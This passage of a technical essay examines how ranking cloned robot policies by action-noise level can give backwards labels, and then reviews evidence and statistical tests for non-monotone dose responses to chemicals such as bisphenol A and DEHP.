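With the 20 levels from 0 to 0.95 that Brown and colleagues used for their robots, success falls steadily from 0.05 onwards, so only 19 of the 190 pairs are backwards, all of them involving level 0. With their Atari levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), none of the ten pairs is backwards. The error rate goes from 50% to 10% to zero across the three cases, even though the clone and the task are the same.

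The reversal also doesn't show up at the five Atari noise levels, because success peaks between 0.02 and 0.25 and no level falls between those two. The labels built from these levels are fine on average. They would become unreliable if someone took a plot of the five points as proof that noise always does harm and then added finer levels to get more pairs.

Counting pairs of levels exaggerates some errors, though. At an epsilon of 0.6 the robot succeeds only about six times in a million, but that still counts as better than a level at which it never succeeds. Most pairs of runs are ties in which both robots fail, so the last column below covers only pairs in which exactly one run succeeds. It gives the share of those pairs in which the failed run is labelled as better.

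| Levels | Backward pairs of levels | Pairs of runs with one success | Of those, wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 | 5 of 10 | 20% | 51% |
| 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 | 19 of 190 | 5% | 10% |
| The same, at least 0.3 apart | 14 of 105 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0 of 10 | 7% | 2% |

With the five small levels, the labels are no better than chance. Dropping pairs less than 0.3 apart raises the share of backward level pairs from 10% to 13%, but it removes nearly all the harmful labels. The ones it leaves compare a robot that never succeeds with one that almost never does. Ties are still a problem because the loss treats every label as a real preference.

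The clean result for the Atari levels depends on how dangerous the walkway is. If the walkway took two steps to cross instead of 20, success at those five levels would be 22%, 63%, 39%, 19% and 6%. The ranking would then get two of the ten pairs backwards, and success would peak at a level near 0.17. A schedule that gives a correct ranking on one task can therefore give a wrong one on another.

### Why copying produces stuck policies

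Brown and colleagues ran into this problem in Breakout. After losing a ball, the player has to release a new one, and a clone that always takes its most likely action may never do so. Their lowest noise level for Atari was above zero, which probably prevented many wrong labels. But their Atari plots also start at that level (the appendix gives it as 0.01 in one place and 0.02 in another), so the plots omit the part of the curve where a reversal was most likely.

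A clone can get stuck where its demonstrator didn't. One explanation comes from language models that learn by copying a larger model's reasoning, which is a form of behavioural cloning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, got stuck repeating itself in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems when it always chose the most likely next word, compared with 4% for its teacher.

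Their explanation works for doors as well. Say there are n kinds of door, equally common, and each needs a different action. The demonstrator picks the right action with probability 1 − p and pauses with probability p. If the clone can't tell the doors apart, the best fit to the data gives

pausing: p, each way of opening: (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and five kinds of door, pausing has a probability of 30% and each way of opening has 14%. The demonstrator opens doors most of the time, but the clone's single most likely action is to pause, so it pauses forever. This happens with as few as three kinds of door. If the clone sampled its actions from the same probabilities, it would pick the right one in 14% of steps and get through within 50 steps more than 99.9% of the time.

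*Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) describes clones that alternate between left and right when they always take the most likely action. The remedy was to sample actions, which let the agent reach goals it otherwise missed.

Another cause is that a clone can learn to repeat its last action. In most demonstrations the next action resembles the previous one, so a clone that sees its own recent past can predict well this way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) trained clones to avoid this shortcut and got higher rewards in all six test environments. On a simulated walking robot, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296.

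Much larger robot policies get stuck too. *CoachSI* (2026) tested two that could carry out individual household subtasks in 79% and 86% of attempts. On longer tasks they often stalled, and 97% of continuations from a stalled state made no progress in the next 320 steps. Replacing the general instruction with the correct next subtask made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete it. This was a gain of 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 3% to 13%, so even the right instruction usually failed. Naming a wrong subtask worked less well than keeping the general instruction, so random changes to the instruction would be a poor way to free these robots. *CoachSI* didn't test random actions.

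*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an episode much like the door example. A simulated robot looking for an apple keeps retrying a forward move that fails, and the episode ends without success. When a correction method replaces some of those retries with turns and backward moves, the robot finishes the task. The failing policy was already sampling its actions, but sampling can't help much when the policy gives nearly all its probability to the blocked move. Epsilon-greedy noise would still try the alternatives because it doesn't depend on those probabilities. This is one hand-picked episode, so it only illustrates what can happen.

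### When no fixed rule works

A better clone would take the correct action at the door. In some other problems, two situations look the same but need different actions, so every fixed rule fails, however well the policy has learned.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states and two actions. In one state, action B earns the agent R and moves it to the other state, while action A loses it R and leaves it where it is. In the other state, A and B swap roles. The agent can't see which state it is in and has no memory.

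If it always takes the same action, it earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. With future payoffs discounted by a factor γ per step, its best possible return is R − γR/(1 − γ). If it flips a coin each time, it expects zero at every step. The coin is therefore better by

R(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ),

which is positive whenever γ is above one half and grows without limit as R does. So the best random policy without memory can beat every deterministic one by any margin.

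If a clone always picks B and epsilon-greedy noise is added, its long-run average payoff per step is −R(1 − ε)², which rises from −R with no noise to 0 with fully random actions. Every increase in noise improves the payoff, so ranking by noise level would put every pair of noise levels in the wrong order. D-REX rules this case out by assuming that the demonstrations beat random play.

The return can also peak at an intermediate noise level. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) plots the return in a three-state problem where the agent sees nothing, and the best policy takes action 1 about 39% of the time. A clone that always took action 0 would reach that mixture at an epsilon of 0.78, so the best noise level needn't be small.

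Two later theorems limit where this argument applies. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that if an observation can come from only one state, some policy that acts deterministically on that observation does at least as well as any random one. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that the number of states that look alike bounds how much randomness an optimal memoryless policy needs. So when a robot can see everything relevant, noise can improve a policy only by correcting its errors.

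Acting randomly also earns much less than acting on information. In the two-state example, an agent that saw the state would earn R at every step, while the coin flipper averages zero. Even without seeing the state, an agent with one bit of memory could alternate between A and B, which Singh and colleagues point out earns R at every step after the first, if not from the start.

### Measured curves with a peak

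Plenty of evidence shows that policies get stuck, but few researchers have measured performance across noise levels and found that it peaks at a moderate level. Nobody seems to have published this result for a cloned robot policy under epsilon-greedy noise. The closest results involve a different kind of policy or noise.

*Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (Liu, Werfel and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest curves. Its robots drive towards randomly placed goals and stop whenever another robot is close in front. The noise is a random error in each robot's heading, with standard deviation σ in radians. Without noise, the simulated robots block one another and stay jammed. Once σ passes a critical value, large jams dissolve and the number of goals reached per second peaks. Beyond that, noise mostly lengthens the trip, by a factor of about e^(σ²/2), which is 1.6 at σ = 1 and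 3.1 at σ = 1.5.

Experiments with small physical robots gave curves of the same shape, with the peak at higher noise when the arena was more crowded. Each point averages only six trials, but the peaks matched those in the simulations. This is good evidence that noise can free stuck robots in practice. But Liu and colleagues wrote the control rules by hand, and the obstacles were other robots, which also moved at random.

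A robot that headed straight for its goal and picked a random direction only when blocked reached about twice as many goals as one with constant noise. Similarly, if noise acted only at the door in the door example, the probability of success would be 1 − (1 − ε/4)^50, which rises with ε and is nearly 1 at ε = 1. Robot engineers already use this idea. *STEP* (2026) adds a random disturbance only when a robot's planned actions have almost stopped changing. A small disturbance was enough in simulation, but real robots needed a larger one to overcome friction. Ranking runs by the size of such a disturbance could easily get the order backwards.

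The best example of a policy that actually learned by copying comes from an artificial maze. Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to imitate walks through a graph with five branches, where the walker sometimes jumps back to the start. They varied the temperature, which controls how often the network departs from its most likely choice. At a temperature of zero, the network bounced between the start and the first junction and almost never reached the goal. At a temperature of 1, it succeeded 72% of the time. At very high temperatures, accuracy fell slightly because the network sometimes chose moves that the graph didn't allow. Randomness had the same two effects at the door and on the walkway, though the second effect is weaker here.

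Two other results give weaker evidence of the same effect. In *ComplexMimic* (2026), a simulated human figure imitates recorded movements, and its success rate was 86.7% at a sampling temperature of 0.5, 90.6% at 1.0 and 89.8% at 1.5. The rise is modest, and the later drop could be chance. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found that a language model controlling a body solved its task more often with moderate noise, and that conditions with more repeated action sequences had lower success (a correlation of −0.69). That noise was added to the model's observations, not its actions.

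Action noise may not improve a competent cloned policy at any strength. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) reports a robot policy that succeeded in 81.0% of single attempts without noise. It did worse with both kinds of action noise tested, at all five strengths of each. With one kind, success fell with each increase in strength, from 79.4% at the weakest to 67.1% at the strongest. With the other, success rose and fell between 76.9% and 79.4% over the first four strengths, then dropped to 54.9%. Counting no noise as a level, ranking by noise would misorder three of the 15 pairs of measured averages for the second kind, probably because the underlying success rate is flat over those four strengths.

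### What a better clone changes

The door clone is an extreme case because it gets stuck in every episode. Suppose instead that it pushes forever in a share q of episodes and opens the door straight away in the rest. Success is then

[1 − q(1 − ε/4)^50] × (1 − 3ε/4)^20.

| Stuck in | ε = 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Backward pairs of these five levels | Backward pairs of the 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
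| 100% of episodes | 0% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 2% | 5 of 10 | 19 of 190 |
| 75% | 25% | 31% | 28% | 17% | 2% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 190 |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 190 |

A little noise raises the success rate by 12.5ε in stuck episodes and lowers it by 15ε in the others, so it helps on average only if q is above 15/27.5, or about 55%. Below that, the curve falls from the start. In the bottom row, the clone gets stuck in half the episodes and noise still turns some of those into successes, but the average doesn't show this because the losses in the other episodes are larger.

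Better training can keep a policy from getting stuck. In *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation* (2022), an ordinary clone exploring a game world got stuck for very long periods in 14 of 20 games. A clone trained with human corrections almost never did. Pipis and colleagues got a similar result in an easier version of their maze. Without randomness, the network kept returning to branches it had already tried and succeeded 44% of the time, compared with about 99% with sampling. When they changed the training walks to favour branches not yet visited, it succeeded every time without randomness.

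In a looser parallel, *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds noise to training data instead of to a running policy. As the policy improved over repeated rounds of human correction, the best noise level fell from 8–16 to 2–4, and levels of 12 and 16 did harm in the late rounds.

These results suggest that a reversal is most likely at small noise levels and with weak clones. But a policy that is worse than random overall must have a reversal somewhere, and it may extend to high noise. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes such a policy, an agent that was trained by reinforcement learning on 50 mazes and then scored lower on new mazes than the random policy it had started from.

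It is also hard to tell from training metrics whether a clone is good enough. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained clones on practically unlimited simulated demonstrations. Clones that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely on two simple manipulation tasks, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. Clones given their recent history matched the demonstrations more closely but sometimes performed worse, possibly because they learned to repeat their previous action.

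## Chemicals whose effect reverses as the dose rises

The stuck robot did best with a little noise and badly with a lot. Toxicologists have long argued over whether a chemical's effect can likewise grow with the dose up to a point and then shrink or reverse. Regulators care about the answer because they use animal tests at high doses to decide which low doses are safe for people.

The practice goes back to Paracelsus, a 16th-century physician who wrote that "solely the dose determines that a thing is not a poison". Toxicologists shorten this to "the dose makes the poison". Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, point out that the short version differs slightly from the original, and that people have taken it to mean that harm grows in proportion to the dose.

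In a typical safety test, a laboratory gives groups of animals different doses and looks for the highest one that does no detectable harm, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). Regulators divide the NOAEL by a safety factor, often 100, and treat the result as a safe daily intake for people. The laboratory may never test that lower dose. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* argued in 2009 that predicting low-dose effects from high doses works only if the response never reverses direction as the dose rises.

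A dose response is non-monotone if its slope changes sign somewhere in the range of doses tested. Its graph often looks like a U or an upside-down U.

One kind of reversal is hormesis, which *Non-Genomic Effects of Xenoestrogen Mixtures* defines as stimulation at low doses and inhibition at high ones. The low-dose effect is often beneficial, for example when mild stress provokes a repair response that overshoots. *The frequency of U-shaped dose responses in the toxicological literature* reports a search of 20,285 articles, of which 195 passed strict entry rules. These contained 668 dose responses, and 245 of them (37%) met the criteria for hormesis. But the 245 came from only 86 articles, or 0.4% of those searched. The 37% describes a small, selected set of studies, and the 0.4% is out of a total that includes thousands of articles that could not have shown hormesis, so neither is the share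 of chemicals that show it.

Research on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, posed the sharper challenge. Vandenberg, Colborn and colleagues (2012) reviewed this research in *Hormones and Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals* and called non-monotone responses "remarkably common" for both natural hormones and endocrine disruptors. They concluded that where such responses occur, the effects of low doses can't be predicted from those of high doses, and that safety testing has to change.

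### Two monotone effects that add up to a peak

A non-monotone curve doesn't need an exotic cause. Suppose a chemical stimulates an animal through one process and inhibits it through another. Each effect rises with the dose d and levels off, and the net effect is

effect(d) = A × d/(d + K₁) − B × d/(d + K₂).

A is the maximum stimulation and B the maximum inhibition. Stimulation reaches half its maximum at dose K₁, and inhibition at dose K₂. With A = 100, K₁ = 1, B = 150 and K₂ = 100, stimulation has a lower maximum than inhibition but takes effect at much lower doses.

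| Dose | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Inhibition | 0 | 1 | 14 | 75 | 100 | 136 |
| Net effect | 0 | 49 | 77 | 24 | 0 | −36 |

The net effect peaks at a dose of about 7.8 and returns to zero near 200. If the two processes were equally strong (A = B), the net curve would change direction whenever K₁ and K₂ differed.

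A safety test could easily miss the reversal. At doses of 200, 600 and 2,000, the net effect is about 0, −29 and −43, which looks like an ordinary monotone decline with a NOAEL of 200. Dividing that by a safety factor of 100 gives a "safe" dose of 2, where the net effect is +64, larger in magnitude than any effect the test measured. This matters if the stimulation is harmful.

*Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), a report by the Scientific Committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes several real cases. Caffeine makes mice and rats move more by blocking a receptor for adenosine, but at high doses it also acts on other targets, and the animals slow down. Ethanol follows a similar pattern. When researchers injected ethanol and two of its breakdown products, acetaldehyde and acetate, separately into rats' brains, increasing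 doses of ethanol or acetaldehyde first raised movement and then lowered it, while acetate only lowered it. Acetate may therefore account for some of the sedation at high doses of ethanol.

Sometimes both effects involve the same receptor. Nicotine activates its receptors and then desensitises them, so they stop responding. *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors* (Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2015) lists other possible mechanisms: two receptors with opposite effects and different affinities for the chemical, hormonal feedback, and changes in how the body breaks the chemical down. *Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals* describes a computer model in which gene activity changed direction as the dose rose simply because a foreign chemical acted on hormone receptors already partly occupied by the body's own hormone.

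Essential nutrients are the least controversial case. Too little of a vitamin causes deficiency and too much is toxic, so the risk of harm follows a U-shaped curve as the dose rises. Deficiency and excess usually cause different harms, and regulators already account for both by setting an acceptable range of intake instead of only an upper limit.

They can also handle some other non-monotone effects without new methods. Tropane alkaloids, plant poisons that sometimes contaminate food, slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at higher ones. EFSA based its limit on the dose that didn't slow the heart, so that limit also protects against the faster heartbeat.

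### Six checks on claims in the literature

After a 2012 meeting on low-dose effects, EFSA commissioned institutes in France, Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands to review the evidence. Beausoleil and colleagues published the review in 2016. They screened about 10,000 studies and kept 49 reliable animal studies with 202 data sets. They could analyse 179 of these data sets, each with at least five dose groups and an untreated control group.

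They asked six questions about each data set, and counted a checkpoint as met if the answer was no.

1. Could random fluctuation around a flat line explain the pattern?
2. Could random fluctuation around a monotone curve explain it?
3. Could a single outlying dose group explain it?
4. Is the effect in one of the two directions smaller than 5%?
5. Is the curve steeper than is biologically realistic?
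6. Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

The first two checkpoints used significance tests, and the reviewers judged the other four by looking at the plotted data and its confidence intervals. The first checkpoint is necessary because measured averages zigzag even when a chemical has no effect. If six groups differ only by chance and every order of their averages is equally likely, only 2 of the 720 possible orders steadily rise or steadily fall, and the rest go up and down.

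Ten of the 179 data sets (6%) met all six checkpoints, and 36 (20%) met five. In most of the others, a single outlying dose group probably explained the apparent change of direction. *Evaluating the evidence for non-monotonic dose-response relationships* (Varret, Beronius and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the review, added that even the ten that met all six needed replication, because something peculiar to one experiment could have produced the result. EFSA's *Update on non-monotonic dose response* summarised the review as not supporting non-monotonic curves "as a common phenomenon" for substances relevant to food safety.

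The 6% figure is closer to the share of claimed non-monotone responses that survived scrutiny than to the share of chemicals with such curves, because the reviewers searched for studies that mentioned these responses. Not every study they included claimed to have found one. A bisphenol A study was included because its researchers had looked for a non-monotone response, although they reported finding none. The review also excluded hormones and pharmaceuticals, for which non-monotone curves are better established.

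A year earlier, Lagarde and colleagues had reached a much higher figure, rating 82 of 148 claims (55%) about endocrine disruptors and natural hormones as moderately to highly plausible. Beausoleil worked on both reviews, so different loyalties probably don't explain the gap. Unlike the later review, the earlier one included hormones and experiments on cells and accepted studies with only three doses and a control. Its standard was also lower. Four doses that differed significantly from the control earned 16 points, enough for a "moderate" rating, while reproducing the result earned only three more.

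The outlier checkpoint can reject a real non-monotone response. If the tested doses are far apart, a real peak may cover only one of them and look just like a fluke. Four sets of caffeine data failed this checkpoint, but More and colleagues accepted all four as non-monotone because the biology is well understood. The count of ten probably understates the number of real non-monotone responses among the 179, though nobody can tell from it by how much.

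### Ten thousand simulated curves

Chevillotte and colleagues reanalysed the same literature with a different method. For each experiment, their program uses the results in every dose group to simulate new values that the same experiment could plausibly have produced. It compares the simulated dose groups statistically and classifies the curve as flat, rising, falling, U-shaped, upside-down U-shaped or more complex. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the share of simulated curves with each shape as the probability of that shape. They applied the method to 122 dose–response curves from 28 publications, and later added four criteria for judging how robust each result was.

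The answer can depend heavily on how the program draws its values. More and colleagues report results from Monte Carlo sampling, which draws values at random, and from Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the range of likely values.

| Data | Shape in question | Monte Carlo | Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate after tropane alkaloids, at 2 hours | U | 66% | 99.98% |
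| Body weight of newborn rats after bisphenol A | Upside-down U | 59% | 46% |
| Sperm count in rats after bisphenol A | U | 48% | 0% |

One method made a U-shaped curve and a rising curve look about equally likely for the sperm data, while the other made a rising curve look certain. Even draws probably make the simulated averages vary less, so each simulation largely repeats the pattern already in the data. Either way, these percentages shouldn't be read as the chance that the true curve has a given shape.

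Resampling also can't detect that a whole dose group was a fluke, because the fluke carries over into every simulated curve. It gave the solvent acetonitrile a 100% probability of a non-monotone effect on a brain enzyme in mice, even though the same data failed the outlier checkpoint. Chevillotte and colleagues advised assessing biological plausibility first and gave no fixed rule for interpreting the percentages.

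More and colleagues decided borderline cases on biological grounds. They accepted a non-monotone response with a probability of 78% for rosmarinic acid, a plant compound that reduced fear in mice. They rejected two claims with probabilities of 77% about patches of altered liver cells in rats, even though both had met five checkpoints. They concluded that no statistical method is yet a gold standard, and that different methods may disagree when used alone.

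In their recommended procedure, the assessor first checks where the curve changes direction. A change at high doses doesn't affect a safe level that regulators set from the lowest harmful doses. If the change is at low doses, the assessor asks whether the effect is "apical", meaning a change in the whole animal such as reduced fertility, and whether other experiments support it. If the effect is an earlier step, such as a change in a hormone, the assessor must work out whether it leads to harm.

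### Bisphenol A

More and colleagues tried this procedure on two chemicals. Bisphenol A, used in some plastics and can linings, had 35 data sets in the 2016 review, more than any other substance EFSA regulates. Those data sets came from four studies, none of which met more than four checkpoints for any effect.

Better data came from CLARITY-BPA, a large American programme in which government and university laboratories studied rats from the same experiment. The university researchers received coded samples, so they didn't know which animals had been given bisphenol A. Montévil and colleagues used some of these samples to study the mammary glands of 21-day-old rats, and in 2020 reported a non-monotone response with a sudden change between doses of 25 and 250 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

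The campaign group Health and Environment Alliance (HEAL), in its *Questions & Answers* (2020), described this as "new and precise evidence" confirmed by several measurements in one rigorous analysis. More and colleagues objected that the researchers had apparently chosen the position of the step after looking at the data. A test of whether the dose groups differed at all gave p = 0.03 for one measurement and p = 0.06 for another, and the 25-microgram group seemed to cause the difference. Neither a straight-line fit (p = 0.76) nor a parabolic fit (p = 0.23) showed a dose response.

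Choosing a curve to match the data and then testing it on the same data does make a false positive more likely. The study also measured 91 features of the gland, so a few low p-values would turn up by chance. The failed fits are weaker evidence, because a parabola is a poor match for a response confined to one dose and could easily miss a real one. A new experiment with several doses around 25 micrograms would be a much better test than fitting another curve to the old results.

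The findings on sperm quality replicated poorly. One study in mice found an upside-down U, one in rats found a U, and the main CLARITY-BPA study found neither. Body weight in newborn rats showed a possible upside-down U that had disappeared at later ages. More and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not clearly indicate a non-monotone response to bisphenol A. Their conclusion concerns the shape of the curve and doesn't mean that bisphenol A is harmless.

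### DEHP

The committee found a more convincing case in the second chemical, DEHP, which is one of the phthalates, a group of compounds that make plastics flexible. Andrade and colleagues gave pregnant and nursing rats ten different doses and measured aromatase, an enzyme that turns testosterone into oestrogen, in the brains of their pups. In newborn males, low doses reduced the enzyme's activity and high doses raised it. This was the only data set on bisphenol A or a phthalate to meet all six checkpoints, and the data on newborn females from the same experiment met none.

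Several other studies found that low doses of phthalates raised testosterone after birth, while high doses are known to lower it. Ge and colleagues dosed young male rats from three weeks of age. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, testosterone rose and puberty began at 39.7 days, versus 41.5 in untreated rats. At 750 milligrams per kilogram, testosterone fell and puberty began later, at 46.3 days.

Hormonal feedback may explain the reversal. DEHP reduces the amount of testosterone that each hormone-producing cell in the testis makes. The pituitary gland responds by signaling for more testosterone, and under long exposure the cells multiply. Suppose a low dose cuts each cell's output to 80% of normal while the number of cells grows by half. Total output is then 1.5 × 0.8, or 120% of normal. If a high dose cuts each cell's output to 40% and the number of cells again grows by half, total output is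 only 60% of normal.

If this explanation is right, exposure in the womb should only lower testosterone in rats, because the feedback doesn't operate before birth. Most studies found this. One reported that a low dose raised testosterone in fetuses, but three others at similar doses did not confirm it.

EFSA's tolerable intake for DEHP and three related phthalates, 50 micrograms per kilogram a day, is based on reproductive harm linked to low testosterone before birth. More and colleagues found that this effect was monotone, so its shape gave them no reason to question the limit. But Oudir and colleagues found raised testosterone in rats that received a daily dose equal to the limit from weaning to adulthood. They tested only three doses, too few to establish the shape of the dose response, and it isn't clear that the increase was harmful. The committee called the non-monotone response biologically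 plausible and recommended more work on its consequences.

### The dispute over how common such curves are

These reviews apply "common" to different sets of substances. Vandenberg and colleagues covered the whole field of hormone research, including natural hormones, while EFSA's reviewers left natural hormones out and looked at substances in food. Their conclusions can therefore both be true.

The deeper disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is thin. Zoeller and Vandenberg argue that the evidence is thin partly because standard tests can't detect curves that reverse as the dose rises. Most official test designs use three doses, which Zoeller and Vandenberg consider too few to determine a curve's shape. *Chemical Effects on Breast Development, Function, and Cancer Risk*, a 2022 review, also notes that laboratories may have to examine mammary tissue from the lower-dose animals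 only if the highest dose causes visible damage. An effect confined to low doses would then be missed.

They also object to asking for a biological mechanism. Regulators accept monotone responses without one, so demanding it only for non-monotone responses could let a risk assessor dismiss a statistically sound result. Working out a mechanism can take decades. Nearly 40 years after production of PCBs was banned, scientists still debate how these industrial chemicals damage the nervous system, though few doubt that they do.

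European assessors must consider, for every suspected endocrine disruptor, how consistent the results are across studies and whether a plausible biological link connects the harm to hormonal activity, according to *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* (Andersson, Arena and colleagues, 2018). This only partly answers the objection, because it concerns the cause of the harm rather than the shape of the dose-response curve.

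Chance alone produces zigzags far more often than steady trends, so it is reasonable to treat the two shapes differently at first. If two independent laboratories find a peak at the same dose, chance is a less likely cause, and the result should count even if nobody can explain it. When an experiment has not been replicated, it is reasonable to ask for a mechanism because little else separates a real peak from a fluke.

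Regulators haven't always met the standards they ask of others when writing their own reviews. In a 2013 draft evaluation, the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that non-monotone curves occur more often in cell experiments, at high doses and after short exposures. The National Research Council (2014) found that three groups had written the draft without a common protocol and mostly without recording how they searched the literature. The council's committee couldn't tell how the agency had reached its conclusion.

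Both sides want studies to test more doses. Food Packaging Forum's *Regulatory relevance of nonmonotonic responses* summarises a 2018 paper by Hill and colleagues that called for more doses over wider ranges, agreed statistical methods, and safe levels based on low-dose harm even when higher doses don't cause it. More and colleagues likewise recommend enough closely spaced doses at the low end, and international agreement on statistics. Because testing extra doses usually requires more animals, they suggest using cell experiments to find where a curve might change direction.

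### Claims and reviews since 2021

The disagreement over bisphenol A has continued. In EFSA's 2023 *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, its experts suggested that the controversy was partly due to a lack of studies designed to detect low-dose effects. They noted that "low dose" has no clear definition, and that EFSA had earlier used it for anything below 5 milligrams per kilogram a day. The disputed 25-microgram dose is 1/200 of that.

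A 2025 review of European pesticide regulation, *Scientific and Regulatory Perspectives on Chemical Risk Assessment of Pesticides*, treats the 2021 opinion as a practical guide to when a non-monotone response needs attention. It argues that a biological response below the official threshold doesn't by itself mean regulation has failed, though it may matter when people are exposed to several similar chemicals at once. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures*, published two months later, calls the ability to produce non-monotone responses a key characteristic of endocrine disruptors. In June 2026, *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health* still described the question as debated and recommended judging each chemical and effect separately.

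Recent claims often have the same weaknesses as earlier ones. In a 2024 experiment, *Exposure to Plasticiser DEHP Affects Eggs Spawned by Blue Mussels*, mussels exposed to 0.5 micrograms of DEHP per litre spawned smaller eggs than either untreated mussels or those exposed to 50 micrograms. The researchers called this a non-monotone response. But with only a control and two doses, the middle group will have the highest or lowest result two times in three by chance, so the claim depends entirely on the reliability of that group's result. EFSA's reviewers would have excluded the study for having too few doses.

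Studies of people offer a wider range of exposures but can't assign them at random. A 2023 Swedish study, *Associations between per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) and diabetes*, measured PFOA, a long-lasting industrial chemical, in people's blood. As PFOA levels rose, diabetes first became less common and then more common. The researchers said this agreed with a study of about 71,000 women, but that study found the opposite pattern, an upside-down U.

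## Testing for a reversal and fitting a curve that allows one

Averages rise and fall by chance, so toxicologists are suspicious of an apparent reversal. People who rank outputs by noise are more likely to miss a real reversal. They find a statistically significant downward trend and conclude that quality never rises with noise.

The standard trend tests can't rule out a reversal, because their null hypothesis (the claim a test tries to reject) is a flat curve. Rejecting it shows that quality differs between degradation levels and that the overall trend is in the expected direction, but the curve may still rise over part of the range.

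### What trend tests compare

For each pair of levels, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test compares every output from one level with every output from the other and counts how often the less perturbed output is better, with a tie counting as half (the Mann–Whitney count). It then adds up the counts for all pairs and checks whether the total is further from half the number of comparisons than chance would explain.

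Dividing that total by the number of comparisons gives the share of correct labels in degradation ranking, if a tie counts as half correct. A significant result therefore shows that the labels are right more often than wrong overall, but the labels from some pairs of levels may still be mostly backwards.

The robot stuck at the door, for example, always fails without noise and does better at every other noise level. Yet if an experimenter runs it five times at each of the 20 noise levels from 0 to 0.95, and every success rate equals its expected value, the test statistic is −2.1 standard deviations, a significant decline (p = 0.02, one-sided). With 20 runs per level, the number that Chen and colleagues used for their curves, it is −4.2.

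The choice of levels can also hide both the rise and the fall. At levels 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, they almost cancel, and the statistic is about 0.1 even with 20 runs per level.

The Williams test compares averages instead of counting wins. *Claiming trend in toxicological and pharmacological dose-response studies* (Hothorn, 2020) recommends a form that compares the untreated group with the highest dose group, then with the top two groups combined, then with the top three, and so on. The trend is significant if the largest standardised difference is significant. Combining groups helps when the response levels off at high doses, but it can hide a drop at the highest dose.

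One of Hothorn's data sets comes from female rats that received sodium dichromate for 13 weeks. The response is urea nitrogen in the blood, a marker of kidney function.

| Dose | 0 | 62.5 | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average urea nitrogen (mg/dl) | 14.7 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 20.2 | 14.9 |

The highest dose group is back at the untreated level (p = 0.76). But the two highest dose groups together average 2.8 above the untreated group, so the Williams test finds a highly significant rising trend (p < 0.0001). Hothorn interprets this as a rising trend that reverses at 500, which is reasonable given the group averages. But someone who saw only the p-value for the trend would probably expect the highest dose to do the most harm.

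A simple safeguard against this kind of drop is to also require a significant difference between the untreated and highest dose groups. For reversals at low doses, *Tests for strict monotonic trend in bio-medical dose-response relationships* (Hothorn, 2023) proposes a stricter rule. The ordinary trend must be significant, and a confidence interval for each lower dose must rule out any change in the wrong direction larger than a tolerance η.

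The difficulty is choosing η, which researchers seldom fix in advance. In one of Hothorn's examples, water fleas produced at least eight fewer young at the highest concentration of an effluent, but may have produced more at a low one. A researcher could call the decline strictly monotone only by tolerating an increase of more than eight young, which is as large as the effect. Hothorn rightly calls that interpretation unlikely.

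### Testing for a rise and then a fall

The Mack–Wolfe test looks for a curve that rises to a peak and then falls, which statisticians call an umbrella. Write U(i, j) for the number of comparisons in which an output from level j beats one from level i. For a peak at level p, the statistic is

A(p) = sum of U(i, j) for i < j ≤ p, plus sum of U(j, i) for p ≤ i < j.

The first sum counts wins for the higher level on the way up, and the second counts wins for the lower level on the way down.

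Washington University in St. Louis' *Umbrella Tests for one-way layouts* analyzes 26 measurements of the metabolic rate of fasting deer, grouped into six two-month periods. With the peak at July–August, the test counts pairs in which the measurement from the period nearer the peak is higher. There are 117 such pairs on the rising side and 40 on the falling side, and the total of 157 is 4.2 standard deviations above the 85.5 expected by chance. A Jonckheere–Terpstra test on the same data gives only 0.6 standard deviations (p = 0.28) because the rise and fall largely cancel.

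If nobody knows where the peak is, the analyst can calculate a standardised A(p) for every level and take the largest. The threshold must then be higher, because each level is another chance to find a high value. For a version of the test that uses survival times, Chen and Wolfe (2000) calculate in *Umbrella Tests for Right-Censored Survival Data* that the 5% threshold for five equal groups rises from 1.64 to 2.28. The analyst can instead shuffle the data between groups many times and count how often the largest value is at least as high as the real one. For the deer, that happened in four of 100,000 shuffles.

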